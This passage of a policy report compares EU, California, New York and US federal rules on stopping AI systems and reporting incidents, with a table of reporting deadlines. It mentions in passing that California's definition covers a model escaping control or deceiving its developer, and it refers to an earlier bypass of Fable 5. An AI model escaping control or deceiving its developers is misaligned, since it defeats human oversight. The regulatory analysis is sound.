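Stopping harm and reporting it to the authorities are separate legal obligations. The industry also separates them, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) covers each in its own part. NIST's workshop slides of the same title (2026) define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. A company can report on time without stopping the system, and one that stops the system within minutes can still break the law by reporting late.

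The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duties to intervene, but these duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies the system, from the deployer, which uses it. The operator of a live system may be either or both.

- Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
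- Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.
- Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

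Article 14 requires a working stop button but does not specify when anyone must press it. Article 26 does, but it refers to use in line with the instructions, and it is unclear how this applies when outsiders are manipulating the system. Neither article sets a time limit in hours.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most public chatbots are not classed as high-risk, so even after those dates the Act will not generally require a stop button on a system like Tay or Grok.

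For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act relies on the regulator instead. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. The Commission could therefore also force a withdrawal like that of Fable 5, using a procedure written for the purpose rather than export law.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves the choice of measures to the company. A large developer must publish a framework, which must include how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own framework. This gives a response plan some legal force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague, because specific commitments are easier to violate.

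New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiators seem to have dropped this ban in the final talks. Without it, the law mainly requires published safety plans and reports.

Since May 2026, the US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has required online platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty also covers known copies of the image, but it does not require the platform to switch off the tool that made it, so a victim of an image generator like Grok's may have to send a new request for each new picture.

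### Deadlines for reporting

Reporting duties have firmer deadlines, and the details of when each clock starts matter as much as its length.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 15 days | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident |
| The same | A death | 10 days | The same |
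| The same | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The same |
| EU code of practice (most powerful general-purpose models) | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| The same | Serious cyber security breach | 5 days | The same |
| The same | A death | 10 days | The same |
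| The same | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| The same | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

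The Article 73 deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, it should have little practical effect before the postponed dates. Since August 2025, developers have had a duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, which they usually meet by following the voluntary code of practice. A developer that signed the code must send updates at least every four weeks after the first report, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

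In California the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while a warning of imminent danger goes to the police or another suitable authority. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it runs from when a company "determines" that an incident has happened, which gives the company some control over when it starts. Under the 2025 bill, the 72 hours also started when the developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had happened, which would have been harder to postpone.

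Every deadline in the table depends on what the company knows. A company with poor monitoring can therefore stay within the law for weeks while its system does harm, and installing better detectors would bring its deadlines forward. Regulators could reduce this incentive to monitor poorly by asking companies to state in each report when the harm began as well as when they noticed it.

Most of the incidents in the earlier sections would not have met the American definitions. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers some cases, mostly those in which people are hurt, where a model escapes control or deceives its developer, or somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's files. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 injured nobody. The GTG-1002 intrusions came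 before the law and, based on what Anthropic has published, would probably not have met its definition.

The European definition is broader because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so Grok's sexualised images might qualify. If they did, and xAI knew about them by 2 January 2026, the code of practice would have required its first report by 17 January, three days after X announced its second restriction. A company could have met that deadline without removing any images before then.

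Reporting requirements can delay containment. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. A rollback or a memory reset could alter the system in this way. The rule covers investigations, so it probably allows urgent repairs, but a cautious lawyer might still ask engineers to wait. An operator can avoid the delay by saving a copy of the model version, instructions and logs before the change, and by preparing a short notice that staff can send within minutes.
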